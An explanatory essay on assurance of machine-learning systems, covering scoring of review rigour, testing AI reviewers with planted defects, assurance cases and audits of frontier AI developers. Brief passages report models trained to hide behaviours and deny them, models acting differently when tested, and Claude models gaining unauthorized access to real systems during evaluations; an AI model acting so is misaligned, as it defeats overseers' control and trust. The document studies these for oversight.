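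The same grade can involve different amounts of work. The inference model has grade 3 in both plans, but at level D the developers might test it on 299 failure-free approaches, while at level C a separate team might run 2,995 and cover every pair of operating conditions. The coverage and independence entries from the record should therefore appear beside the table.

### Why one total misleads

A plan to review all 40 artefacts informally scores 40, the same as a plan to prove something about ten artefacts and ignore the other 30. Informal review would miss anything that takes careful work to find, while the second plan would leave three-quarters of the system unchecked.

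The grades only give a ranking, but the sum treats them as quantities, as if one proof were worth four informal reviews. Someone could just as reasonably number the grades 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. The 40 informal reviews would still score 40, but the ten proofs would score 100.

A total can also stay the same while a plan gets much worse. Suppose the level C team drops its check of the test set, which loses three points, and upgrades its reviews of the learning plan, the settings record and the training curves from grade 1 to grade 2. The sum is still 88, but nobody has checked the images on which every accuracy figure depends.

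It is better to compare plans artefact by artefact than by their totals. Here the level C plan is at least as rigorous as the level D plan on every line, so it is the more rigorous plan. When each plan is more rigorous on some lines, people have to argue about those artefacts and the hazards linked to them, which they could avoid doing if they compared only totals.

### A certification score out of 100

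Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, proposed a more elaborate total for machine-learning systems at level D. They make a good case for automation. Certifying each component by hand is laborious and gives inconsistent results, and the data sets are too big for people to read. Automated checks are repeatable, and a team can rerun them in service to detect shifts in the data or the model's performance. Repeatable checks are especially useful when every retraining forces the team to redo much of its testing.

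The scoring is harder to defend. Assessors give each activity a score out of 100, combining their own marks with the share of automated checks passed. The weighted sum of the activity scores gives a score for each of four processes, and the weighted sum of the process scores gives the final score. Assurance is rated "optimal" at 90 or more, strong from 80, moderate from 70, limited from 60 and insufficient below 60.

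Sridhar and colleagues tried this on Air Sight, a system that identifies military and civilian vehicles from surveillance aircraft:

| Process | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 78.2 | 0.30 | 23.5 |
| Verification and validation | 90.0 | 0.35 | 31.5 |
| Quality assurance | 52.5 | 0.20 | 10.5 |
| Configuration management | 61.5 | 0.15 | 9.2 |
| Total | | | 74.7 |

The result is "moderate assurance", although quality assurance would be "insufficient" by itself. Quality assurance scored low because operators had trouble interpreting the AI's decisions in complex, fast-changing situations, and because monitoring had revealed vehicles and conditions that were missing from the training data.

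The average can hide a serious weakness in one area. If Air Sight had no monitoring after certification, its total would fall only to 70.8, which is still "moderate". With the same weights, a system that scored zero for model performance and 100 for everything else would be useless, yet it would total 91.25 and be rated "optimal assurance".

The monitoring score of only 55 matters because Sridhar and colleagues would rely on periodic checks for drift. They conclude that Air Sight won't need full recertification during a typical operating life. The scores also don't show the underlying measurements. Robustness testing scored 92, but recall was 75% when the team added noise to the images, so the system missed a quarter of the vehicles.

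This is a preliminary trial on a low-criticality system, and the profile lists every component score, so a careful reader can find the weak ones. But most people will remember the band. A minimum score for each activity, fixed in advance, would prevent the worst results. A minimum for each process wouldn't be enough, because a system that scored zero for model performance could still score 75 for verification and validation. The automated checks are worth keeping even without the total.

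### When AI agents do the reviewing

Hours have always been a rough guide to how thorough a review is. Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, had 34 students look for weaknesses, some of them planted, in the requirements for two video games. Longer inspections were associated with poorer results. The students also found fewer weaknesses with ChatGPT's help and saved no significant time, though they were novices using the older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models.

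With AI reviewers, time is almost useless as a guide. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, gave eight agents 265 real code changes that had introduced security flaws. Four of the results show the problem:

| Agent | Flaws found | Minutes per review | Estimated cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | 3.3 | $0.60 |
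| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 20.8 | $4.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 1.4 | $0.44 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 11.5 | $3.33 |

Claude Opus 5.5 found about as many flaws as GLM 5.3 in a fifteenth of the time. MiniMax M3 took eight times as long as Claude and found fewer than half as many flaws.

More stages don't guarantee a better review either. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, planted nine defects in each of 47 design documents. A five-stage AI review took five times as long as a single AI reviewer and found 45% of the defects, compared with 50%. (Both figures are low partly because a third of the defects were undetectable from the document alone.)

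*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents should replace human reviewers altogether, because people can't keep up with AI-written code and their reviews become a formality under time pressure. This complaint about human review is plausible, but a team that accepts it still needs to know how much the agents miss, and it can't learn that from the hours spent on review or the length of the agents' reports.

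*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) suggests always reporting time saved beside the extra defects that get through. Dividing the time saved per task by the extra defects per task gives the break-even time per defect. If an AI tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more defects per 100 tasks, it saves time overall only if each extra defect takes less than 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes to deal with later. For the runway finder, a taxiway labelled as a runway could easily take more than ten hours to deal with, even if someone finds it before the first flight.

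### Testing reviewers with planted defects

A team can measure a reviewer directly by planting known defects in copies of its artefacts, mixing them with clean copies, and counting the defects caught and the false alarms. For the runway finder, the team might shift some labels onto a taxiway, remove fog from the training set but leave it in the ODD, and swap feet for metres in a requirement. Because the team knows how many defects it planted, it can calculate IEEE's effectiveness measure with a complete denominator, which is normally unavailable.

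False alarms matter as much as caught defects when measuring a check, because a check that rejected everything would catch every defect. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) tested the checks on its AI-written analysis tools with 65 planted defects and 69 clean changes. The checks stopped 64 of the defects. With the AI reviewer switched off, 46 got through. But the reviewer rejected 40 of the clean changes, mostly because it judged their tests incomplete, and many of those objections were fair. The eight models tried as the reviewer each caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached them, and rejected between 0 and 40 of the clean changes.

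The planted defects should also vary in difficulty. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, put 357 errors into scientific papers, some subtle, some clear and some blatant. Detection generally rose with severity, so a test made up of blatant errors would overstate how well the reviewer detects subtler ones. Three leading models given the same prompt differed by about 50 percentage points in detection rate, so the entry "reviewed by AI" is almost uninformative unless it includes the model's name.

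Small tests leave wide uncertainty. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026), AI auditors examined 12 defective software packages that had all passed formal proof. The completed audits caught all 12 defects, but the lower end of the 95% interval for the catch rate is 76%. By the failure-free formula, a team needs 29 planted defects and no misses to claim a catch rate above 90% with 95% confidence. The experiment also gives reason for caution about grade 4 in the runway plan, since a defective package can pass its proof.

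Repeating the test on the same defects doesn't help much. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) compared ways of running an AI code review, testing each three times on eight cases. One comparison looked significant when the analysis treated the 24 runs as independent (p = 0.017), but not when it treated the three runs of each case as related (p = 0.0625). Kwon estimates that the comparison needed 12 to 25 cases rather than more repeats of the same eight.

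### From planted defects to real ones

The catch rate can help estimate how many real defects remain. If a reviewer finds 40 of 50 planted defects, its catch rate is 80%. If it also finds 24 real defects, there were probably about 24 ÷ 0.8 = 30 in total, so about six remain. This assumes that real defects are no harder to find than planted ones. If they are harder and the reviewer catches only 60% of them, there were about 40, and about 16 remain.

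Real defects are often harder to find. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on bugs that people had found in real software. The best agent caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had noticed before the code was accepted, but only 64.2% of those that people discovered afterwards. Agents did much worse on a company's private code, where they more often needed knowledge of the whole project. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), another test on known bugs, the strongest agents found only about a third. Because results vary this much, a published score is a poor guide to a reviewer's performance on runway labels. Yang and colleagues advise developers to build a benchmark from their own software.

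How much a team can rely on an AI reviewer also depends on the kind of artefact being reviewed. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with experts who had reviewed engineering requirements. The best Anthropic model found a median of 47% of the experts' issues and wrongly flagged 11% of the cases where the experts saw none. The models nearly always failed to flag incorrect or unnecessary requirements, and newer models weren't reliably better. In the runway plan, a team could let an AI reviewer check the conversion settings and still want a person to read the system requirements.

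A team can also plant defects in a trained model. In *AuditBench*, Conmy, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, and to deny them when asked. An AI investigator then tried to find the behaviours, and its success depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted them. The runway team could train a network to fail when the sun is low and the runway is wet, then see whether its reviewers notice, but it should plant the fault in more than one way.

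### What the reviewer knew, and when to test again

For an AI reviewer, the independence entry should include what the reviewer had read. In Farrag's experiment, each design document came with a conversation in which the developer and an AI had agreed on decisions. Of the agreed decisions that were missing from the document, a reviewer that saw only the document caught 62.4%, while a reviewer that also saw the conversation caught 94.8%. Both reviewers did about equally well on defects visible in the document itself. A fresh reviewer can check whether a document makes sense to a newcomer, but it needs the original agreements to check whether the document follows them.

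A reviewer who expects few errors can check too little. Lijo had an AI reviewer check briefs containing nine figures each. When the instructions overstated the drafter's reliability tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and missed wrong figures in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it knew the true error rate. Telling a reviewer that the runway labels "have already passed inspection" may have the same effect, so the record should include the reviewer's instructions.

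Using several AI reviewers helps less than it appears to, because they tend to miss the same things. If the eight agents in the security tests had missed flaws independently, there would have been about a 5% chance that at least one of the 265 flaws escaped all of them, but 23 did. A second AI reviewer should therefore not be recorded as independent just because it comes from a different company.

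Umer explains that aviation teams must qualify a checking tool under the standard DO-330 before they rely on its output without fully verifying it by hand. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), an earlier qualification carries over without further work only if the tool's version, requirements and operating environment, among other things, are all unchanged. AI models change every few months, so a team that followed this rule would have to retest its AI reviewer often.

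After each update, the runway team should rerun its planted defects and compare the results one by one, even if the new model's average score is better. GPT-6 sol found 58 security flaws that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 sol, had missed, but missed four that the predecessor had found. The team should also add new defects each time, because a reviewer tuned on the old set may have learned to find only those defects.

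## Justifying that the effort was enough

When the runway team finishes its level C plan, it has test results, a table of grades and a list of open gaps. The regulator then has to decide whether this is enough. An assurance case gives the argument for acceptance by explaining what the completed checks show and how they show it. The UK's Defence Standard 00-56 ties this argument to a specific application and operating environment, so fitting the same network to a different aircraft requires a new case.

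*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates the practice to 1965, when the UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases (assurance cases about safety) in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Regulators set goals, and operators have to argue that they meet them rather than just comply with fixed rules. Offshore oil and the railways adopted safety cases after fatal accidents in the late 1980s, and high-rise housing did so after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

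### A short case for the runway finder

Suppose the top claim is that the runway finder is acceptably safe, within its ODD, as an aid to a crew that also has a conventional landing system. To support it, the team needs a claim about scope (the checks covered everything relevant), a claim about rigour (each check would have exposed the fault it targets) and a claim that the team resolved whatever it found.

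| Claim | Evidence (invented) | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: the inventory lists every relevant artefact | Trace from the inference model back to the raw footage | A contractor sharpened the images with a script nobody listed |
| Scope: the team examined everything on the list | 39 of 40 artefacts examined | Nobody examined the supplier's pretrained model |
| Scope: the ODD includes every condition that matters | Parameter list, test errors sorted by airport | Pale concrete runways confuse the network, and surface colour isn't a parameter |
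| Rigour: the label review would have exposed bad labels | Reviewer caught 40 of 50 planted errors | Real errors are subtler than the planted ones |
| Rigour: the flight tests would have exposed a taxiway error | 2,995 approaches without a failure | The pass criterion accepts regions that lie mostly on a taxiway |
| Resolution: the team dealt with every fault it found | Defect log with all entries closed | Someone closed a defect by declaring its conditions outside the ODD |

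The scope claim does not hold as written because of the pretrained model. The team could reasonably argue instead that tests of the finished network would reveal any fault inherited from that model. But the case would then rely more on those tests, so a weak pass criterion would undermine it more. The claim about the label review also needs to be more modest, because a reviewer who misses a fifth of the planted errors would not have found every bad label.

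Small doubts add up. If the top claim follows from the six claims together, then:

P(top claim is false) ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + d₆

where each *d* is the probability that one of the supporting claims is false. With a 5% doubt about each, the total could reach 30%. Keeping it below 5% would take an average doubt of about 0.8% per claim. The sum is a worst case, but it holds however the claims depend on one another, and Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a conservative approach of this kind for combining confidence in the parts of a case.

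### Assurance 2.0

Engineers can write an assurance case in almost any form, which makes bad reasoning hard to spot. Bloomfield and Rushby proposed a stricter method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which allows only five kinds of step:

| Step | Example for the runway finder |
|---|---|
| Concretion | Replace "acceptably safe" with "marks a taxiway on fewer than one approach in 1,000" |
| Substitution | Carry a result over from the trained model to the inference model, after showing that their outputs match |
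| Decomposition | Split the ODD into day and night approaches and argue about each |
| Calculation | Combine the failure rates of the network and its monitor |
| Evidence incorporation | Attach a test report to the claim it supports |

Each step should normally be deductive, so the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. A side-claim states the condition that makes the deduction valid. For example, splitting approaches into day and night needs a side-claim that every approach is one or the other. Writing this down helps a reviewer notice that an approach at dusk would be a counterexample.

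Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish a measured claim, such as "the network found the runway in 99% of the test images", from the useful claim a team would like to make, such as "the network will find the runway on 99% of approaches". Inferring the second from the first requires a theory, which in Assurance 2.0 is a reusable piece of argument that experts have ideally approved in advance. Conventional software has some of these theories, such as the one connecting a code-coverage result to the absence of unreachable code, but Bloomfield and Rushby find that AI evaluation mostly lacks them.

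They weigh evidence by how much it adds to prior belief in a claim, and by whether it would fit the opposite claim equally well. Suppose a careful label reviewer reports "no serious fault" 95% of the time when there is none and 20% of the time when there is one. Someone who began at 50% confidence that the labels were sound should move to 83% after a clean report:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 0.83

If a checklist passes 95% of label sets whether or not they contain a fault, a pass leaves the confidence at 50%, even when the checklist is signed.

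### What happens to the doubts

Assurance 2.0 calls the objections in the last column of the first table defeaters. A defeater is a claim that expresses a doubt about any part of the case. The team either refutes it with argument and evidence or openly accepts it as a residual risk. Refuted defeaters stay in the file, so a later reviewer with the same worry can see the answer.

Bloomfield and Rushby say work on a case is finished when its conclusion is "indefeasible", meaning that nobody can conceive of new information that would change the judgement. This strict standard is useful, but it depends on the imagination of the people applying it. For example, a team that never thought of concrete runways would judge its case indefeasible and discover the gap only when the aircraft reached one.

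Counting resolved doubts does little to show that the effort was enough. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 18|20 means that the team has resolved 18 of 20 defeaters, or doubts about the case, but the notation doesn't define how much confidence each one adds. A team could invent 80 easy defeaters, resolve them all and report 98|100, even if the two still open were serious. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording each defeater's severity, the assumptions behind it and the reason for including or dismissing it.

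Assurance 2.0 also leaves open how much confidence is enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that practitioners have to propose their own thresholds, and that a case fails if a significant doubt remains that nobody can eliminate or mitigate. Graydon and Kelly (2013), in *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, favour a rule called "as confident as reasonably practicable". Between evidence that is plainly sufficient and evidence that is grossly insufficient, a team must supply every useful kind unless:

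cost of the evidence ≫ remaining risk × expected gain in confidence

If the remaining risk is valued at $50 million and another check would raise confidence by one percentage point, that check is worth $500,000. The team should pay for it if it costs $600,000, but could probably refuse if it costs $20 million. The rule doesn't define where "grossly disproportionate" begins, and Graydon and Kelly acknowledge that not everyone accepts the rule. But a team that follows it must at least explain why it stopped where it did.

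### Why everyday methods don't scale

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a critical system needs orders of magnitude more confidence than an everyday one, and that developers can't achieve this by applying everyday methods with more effort. Nobody has experience of failure rates as low as one in a billion per hour, so an engineer's sense of what works comes from much less reliable systems. Even the best team using ordinary methods may fall far short without realising it.

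Safety arguments are stronger when they rule out a failure altogether. For example, a civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. This is a much stronger argument than saying that the core does contain enough but is very unlikely to melt into the wrong shape. Similarly, an interlock that physically prevents the autopilot from using the runway finder's output below 500 feet would support a stronger claim about touchdown than any number of test landings.

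Bloomfield and Rushby describe the verification of aircraft software as "quite elementary", consisting mainly of code review, static analysis (examining code without running it) and testing, with very little formal proof. These methods seem similar to those used for everyday software. The main differences seem to be that aviation puts more discipline and money into them, and that engineers can understand the code they are checking. Engineers usually can't do this for machine learning, where Bloomfield and Rushby judge that random testing, robustness checks and attempts to provoke failures give "very low confidence". They don't report an experiment to support this expert judgement.

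The required confidence also depends on the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking how much harm a wrong decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether it could be reversed. A regulator might therefore accept a fairly weak case for letting the runway finder silently record its answers for a month, but reject the same case for letting it steer.

### The BIG Argument

Assurance 2.0 provides rules for each step of an argument but less guidance on which subjects the case has to cover. Habli and colleagues at the University of York focus on those subjects. Their argument is "balanced" because it weighs safety against other ethical concerns, "integrated" because it connects the social and technical parts, and "grounded" because it builds on established safety engineering.

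The top-level argument is ethical and covers who benefits and who bears the risk. Below it, a system argument covers hazards, safeguards and human oversight, inside and outside the intended operating conditions. Below that are arguments about the AI models, with separate templates for models trained for one purpose and for general-purpose models. For the runway finder, this structure would add questions that engineers might miss, such as whether people living near the airport bear a risk so that the airline can save fuel.

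Habli and colleagues illustrate the links between levels with an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis. A sudden change in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure can seriously harm a patient. The original model recommended large changes in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The developers changed the training objective to penalize such changes, gave the model information about the relative dose, and retrained it, after which the figure fell to 8%.

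Each part of this argument connects to the next, from the harm to the patient to a term in the training formula, but the argument doesn't establish that 8% is acceptable. That rate is nearly three times the clinicians' rate, and the comparison doesn't show whether the model's extra dose changes would help or harm patients.

The York structure also separates arguments about safety from arguments about confidence. In the main argument, the developers might claim that they have controlled every identified hazard. In a confidence argument attached to that claim, they give reasons to believe the list of hazards is complete by describing how they generated, reviewed and updated it. The scope claim for the runway finder belongs in the confidence argument. The two methods fit together well, since a team could use the York templates to decide what the case must include and Assurance 2.0 to test the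 reasoning.

Little evidence shows that either makes systems safer. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries have adopted safety cases because they look sensible, and that critics have pointed to the lack of robust evidence for them. They also cite the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan in 2006, which showed how a safety case can become a paper exercise.

### The uncertainty that remains

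*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025), a paper for a 2026 safety symposium, examines why arguments about autonomous AI systems leave more doubt than arguments about conventional ones. It identifies extensions to the usual methods and concludes that combining them in one framework "may go some way" towards closing the gaps. This implies that a team could do all the recommended work and still have a weaker argument than is usual in aviation.

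Assurance uncertainty is the doubt that remains about the argument itself. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, trace it to complexity in the environment, in what the sensors can observe, and in the AI system. For example, an airport might have temporary markings that nobody anticipated, the camera might blur them, and the network might respond to the blurred image in a way nobody can explain. More testing can reduce each of these uncertainties, but in an open environment the team can't know how much it hasn't seen.

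Justifying that the effort was enough depends partly on checking the safety argument after deployment. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) starts from the US standard UL 4600, under which an argument is valid only if evidence supports every claim and factual, objective data support the evidence. Confidence in that validity can change as the system operates, so the safety argument has to change too.

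Locherer and colleagues recommend safety performance indicators, which monitor particular claims in the safety argument. An ordinary performance measure might report the share of people a detector finds. A safety indicator might raise an alarm when the detector misses the same person in five successive frames, because the safety argument depends on this not happening. Engineers then look for the cause and update the system or the argument.

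These indicators depend on knowing the right answer, which is often unavailable in service. Habli and colleagues make the same point about monitors for image classifiers. The runway finder is fairly easy to check because, after landing, the airline can compare its output with the aircraft's recorded position. A pedestrian detector is harder to check because, when it misses someone, there may be no record that the person was there.

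### Does more process mean fewer failures?

Justifying effort by compliance with a standard assumes that the checks it prescribes work. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a NASA paper on a 2014 workshop, Graydon and Holloway found little compelling evidence that software safety standards achieve their purpose. They argue that relying on these standards is an experiment because developers find out whether the system is safe only after building it. The experiment is unplanned because nobody collects the data needed to learn from it.

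The ideal data would compare failures in service across assurance levels. In *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (the predecessor of DO-178C), Daniels (2014) found no public figures on the defect rate of level A aviation software, let alone a comparison of all five levels. The closest evidence Daniels cites is Andy German's 2003 article on static analysis of software for the C-130J military transport, which found no significant difference in anomaly rates between levels A and B.

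This result counts against the standard, but only weakly. Levels A and B have nearly the same objectives, so even a very effective standard might produce only a small difference between them. Comparing A with D would be more informative. Static analysis also counts suspicious code, much of which may never cause a failure, and it can't detect a bad requirement. For the same reason, *Experience with static analysis* (Stroud, 2026), a talk about the issues such tools find in software already certified to a high level of safety integrity, is hard to interpret. Those issues show that certified software can contain faults, but they don't show that the certification achieved nothing.

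A similar uncertainty applies to individual techniques. Many case studies report that people find errors when they rewrite informal requirements in a formal language. Habli and Rae (2014), in *Formalism of Requirements for Safety-Critical Software*, point out that the benefit might come from greater precision, the act of rewriting, the expertise of the people who do it, the extra effort, or automated tools, rather than from the formality itself. If the cause is a second expert reading the requirements slowly, a team could get much of the benefit without the formal language. Habli and Rae proposed an experiment to separate these explanations.

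Daniels proposed an experiment for the standard as a whole. One team would verify some existing open-source software to level D. Another would verify it to level C and then do the extra work for B and A, recording defects and effort at each step. The experiment would test only verification, since the developers wouldn't have written the software to the standard. A difference in skill between the two teams could also hide the difference between levels. AI agents could now repeat the work many times on software with planted defects, which would deal with the skill problem, although the results might not apply to human teams.

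Even a large study would struggle to identify the cause. *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (2014) notes that safety also depends on engineers' skills, management, tools and resources. Graydon and Holloway say a standard might work by reducing uncertainty about the software, preventing specific mistakes, teaching good practice and keeping out incompetent developers, or giving regulators the power to insist on improvements. Some workshop participants thought the best teams would still build safe systems without the standards.

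If a standard works mainly by keeping out weak organisations, a complete set of documents is useful to a reviewer because only a competent team could have produced it. It is much weaker evidence of competence once an AI system can write all the documents in an afternoon.

### Reconstructing the argument behind a standard

Researchers can also examine a standard's reasoning without waiting for failure data. Graydon and Kelly treated the Common Criteria, the IT security standard, as an assurance case. They identified the conclusion that users want an evaluation to support, turned the standard's requirements into claims and evidence, and looked for gaps. They then checked the text to confirm each gap. Of 173 apparent problems, 52 came from their own reconstruction, and 60 of the other 121 were cases of missing or inadequate evidence.

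Several of these would matter to the runway team. The standard required formal proofs at the highest level but no evidence that the proof-checking tools were fit for use. It didn't require complete evidence that the delivered product came from the source code the evaluators had examined. It also required developers to explain their choice of assurance requirements, but the accompanying methodology allowed any explanation that had no obvious inconsistencies.

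One analyst did the work over several weeks and didn't claim particular expertise in security. The findings concern an edition that is more than a decade old, and some are debatable. They show gaps in the standard's argument, but not that certified products were insecure. The method is still worth copying because a team whose case depends on compliance can use it to identify which extra evidence to collect.

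In *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards*, Fusani and Lami (2014) draw on years of assessing companies and are more pessimistic about how people apply standards. They report that managers value conformance mainly for selling the product, that engineers often write the documents late, "to show to inspectors", and that assessors interpret the standards in their own ways. Confidentiality agreements kept Fusani and Lami from giving details, and only one of their six examples involves a conformant product that turned out unfit for use.

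### The defence from experience

Aviation's safety record is good evidence against these critics. Daniels noted in 2014 that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software failure. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2024 that no accident to a modern aircraft had resulted from a failure to verify the implementation against its safety requirements.

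Aviation's record is strong evidence that it builds software correctly, but much weaker evidence that it always specifies the right software. In most of the incidents that Daniels reviewed, the software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe in circumstances nobody had foreseen. The fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes fit the same pattern. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute them to a failure to deal with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

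The record also can't show which part of the process was responsible for it. Rushby, quoted by Daniels, thought the aviation standard was probably effective because its rules came from experience and people followed them diligently. He thought safety culture and conservatism outside the standard may also have helped. Pilots contributed too. When a sensor unit failed on a Boeing 777 and disrupted its flight, the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally.

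DO-178B began as a consensus of experts in 1992. Consensus is weaker evidence than a controlled study, but these experts had seen many projects succeed and fail. Daniels warns that because nobody knows why the standard works, someone trying to save money might remove the part that matters. This is a good reason to keep established practices in conventional software, but a much weaker reason to copy them into a new technology and expect the same results.

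### Why the record may not carry over to machine learning

Graydon and Holloway warned that a standard might work better for past systems than for new ones with more complex functions or more autonomy. Machine learning adds to this concern because it weakens the most successful part of aviation's process, showing that an implementation meets its specification. Engineers do this largely by understanding how the implementation works. The runway finder has no full specification, and engineers can't understand its network in this way.

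Getting the requirements right, the part with the worst record, doesn't become easier. The team still has to foresee closed runways, temporary markings and crews that stop looking out of the window. It also has to express many of these requirements through its choice of images, where an omission is harder to see than in a written document.

Learned systems can also build up service records. Waymo's record on injury crashes, for example, is better evidence of its service's safety than any list of completed objectives. But the record doesn't show which of the company's checks were responsible for it, so another developer can't assume that copying the process would produce the same result.

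### Testing a weak justification

Suppose a reviewer receives this summary of the runway case: "The component satisfies every applicable EASA objective at level C and is therefore safe. It completed 2,995 test approaches without a failure. The supplier's pretrained model is out of scope."

Compliance alone doesn't prove that a system is safe, so the reviewer should ask which hazard each objective helps to control and which hazards have no objective. Compliance still belongs in the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby describe arguments based on rules, on the system's behaviour and on its vulnerabilities. For a system that could do great harm, they want all three, with the most weight on behaviour. The reviewer can also check dates, because labelling rules written after the labels were finished can't have guided the work.

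The 2,995 approaches may be good evidence, or the team may have collected them only to confirm what it already believed. The reviewer should ask what result would have led the team to reject the runway finder, and whether anyone wrote that down beforehand. It also helps to ask who chose the airports and whether the team discarded any runs. A team that was looking for faults can usually produce a list of tests it expected the network to fail.

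Calling an omission "out of scope" doesn't explain why it was made. An acceptable entry would give the reviewer specific claims to dispute: the supplier refused to release its training data, the model may therefore contain unknown weaknesses, tests on 14 airports found none, and a named person accepted the remaining risk.

Finally, the reviewer should look at the doubts the team rejected. If the file contains none, the reviewer can write down five, starting with the one about the concrete runway, and time how long the team takes to answer them.

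## Scaling audits of frontier AI developers

A frontier AI model, a general-purpose system at or near the state of the art, has no single agreed purpose, unlike the runway team's component. The same model may write a poem, repair a bank's software and answer a doctor's question. Outsiders assessing its safety therefore have to examine the developer as well as the model.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a way to audit frontier AI developers and grade the result. Auditors would use deep but secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards.

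### Why the usual method breaks down

A grid of operating conditions needs parameters, and nobody knows which ones to use for a general-purpose model. For camera images, engineers could start with the sun's height and the visibility. A 20-word request drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary has 10⁸⁰ possible forms. Most are gibberish, but no short list of properties sorts the rest into grid cells of similar difficulty.

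Assurance levels are just as hard to assign, because they apply to a function in a particular system. Under MIL-STD-882E, the same language model might get a software criticality index of 5 for writing birthday poems and 1 for controlling a drug pump.

Models also change faster than people can check them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model or its surrounding software and users find new uses for it. Documents can also change during a review. In March 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published two reviews of one risk report by the developer Anthropic because Anthropic had revised the report in the meantime.

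Unlike a runway detector, a frontier model can do harm while people are still testing it, so checks that begin just before release come too late to prevent such harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four security evaluations in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' real systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

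The developer also holds most of the evidence. An aviation applicant has to show a regulator its evidence to get approval, whereas an outside evaluator of AI usually has to ask the developer for access. Brundage and colleagues found that most third-party assessments use only public information and products. A developer that grants more access can substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. A model may also behave differently if it detects a test.

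### Four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). As with the Common Criteria levels, a higher level means more confidence in the audit's findings. It doesn't mean the company is safer, since a thorough audit can find serious problems.

| Level | What auditors examine | What they take on trust | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
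| AAL-1 | Mainly particular systems, for a limited time | Much of what the company tells them | Risks elsewhere in the company, and false or incomplete information | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Systems and company-level risks, with more non-public information | Less, because they check more statements against internal evidence | Systems or records that the company conceals | $1 million or more |
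| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Few assumptions | Well-organised deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | The same range, continuously | Too little for a significant deception to succeed | Honest mistakes that neither side thinks to look for | Several million dollars a year |

AAL-1 matches current best practice. Brundage and colleagues think frontier developers in general should start there, and the most advanced companies should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. They judge that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

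If an auditor costs $25,000 a month, a figure assumed here for illustration, the AAL-1 budget pays for 12 to 24 months of one person's work, or two to four months for a team of six. The minimum AAL-2 budget pays for 40 person-months. That is little time to understand a company with thousands of employees, so even at AAL-2 the auditors have to choose what to examine.

Access should grow with the level and scope of the audit. Auditors may need to examine the model's internals, the training process, how computing power is allocated and the records of safety decisions, and to interview staff. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read it on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it. A summary protects secrets, but auditors would then depend on the AI system that wrote it and would have to test that system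 like any other AI reviewer.

### Separating the scope of an audit from its rigour

As the AAL rises, an audit's scope widens from particular systems to the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, information security failures, and social harms such as addiction. They also identify three components that interact to produce risk: digital systems, computing hardware and governance. An audit team could cross the four risks with the three components to make a grid of 12 cells. A test of whether a chatbot helps with cyberattacks would cover only part of one cell (misuse, digital systems).

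Audits also become more rigorous as auditors move from accepting statements to verifying them directly. If a developer states that its test environments have no internet access, an auditor could accept the statement, read the network settings, or try to reach an outside address from inside an environment. All three approaches have the same scope, but only the last would reliably have exposed the misconfiguration at Anthropic's evaluation partner. Repeating that check in every test environment would widen the scope.

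The AALs combine an audit's scope and rigor in one number, so they don't fit well when an audit is strong on one and weak on the other. For example, an auditor might read documents about every part of a company and test nothing, or spend a month attacking a single safeguard. A useful audit report would state the AAL and also list what the auditors examined and how they verified each claim.

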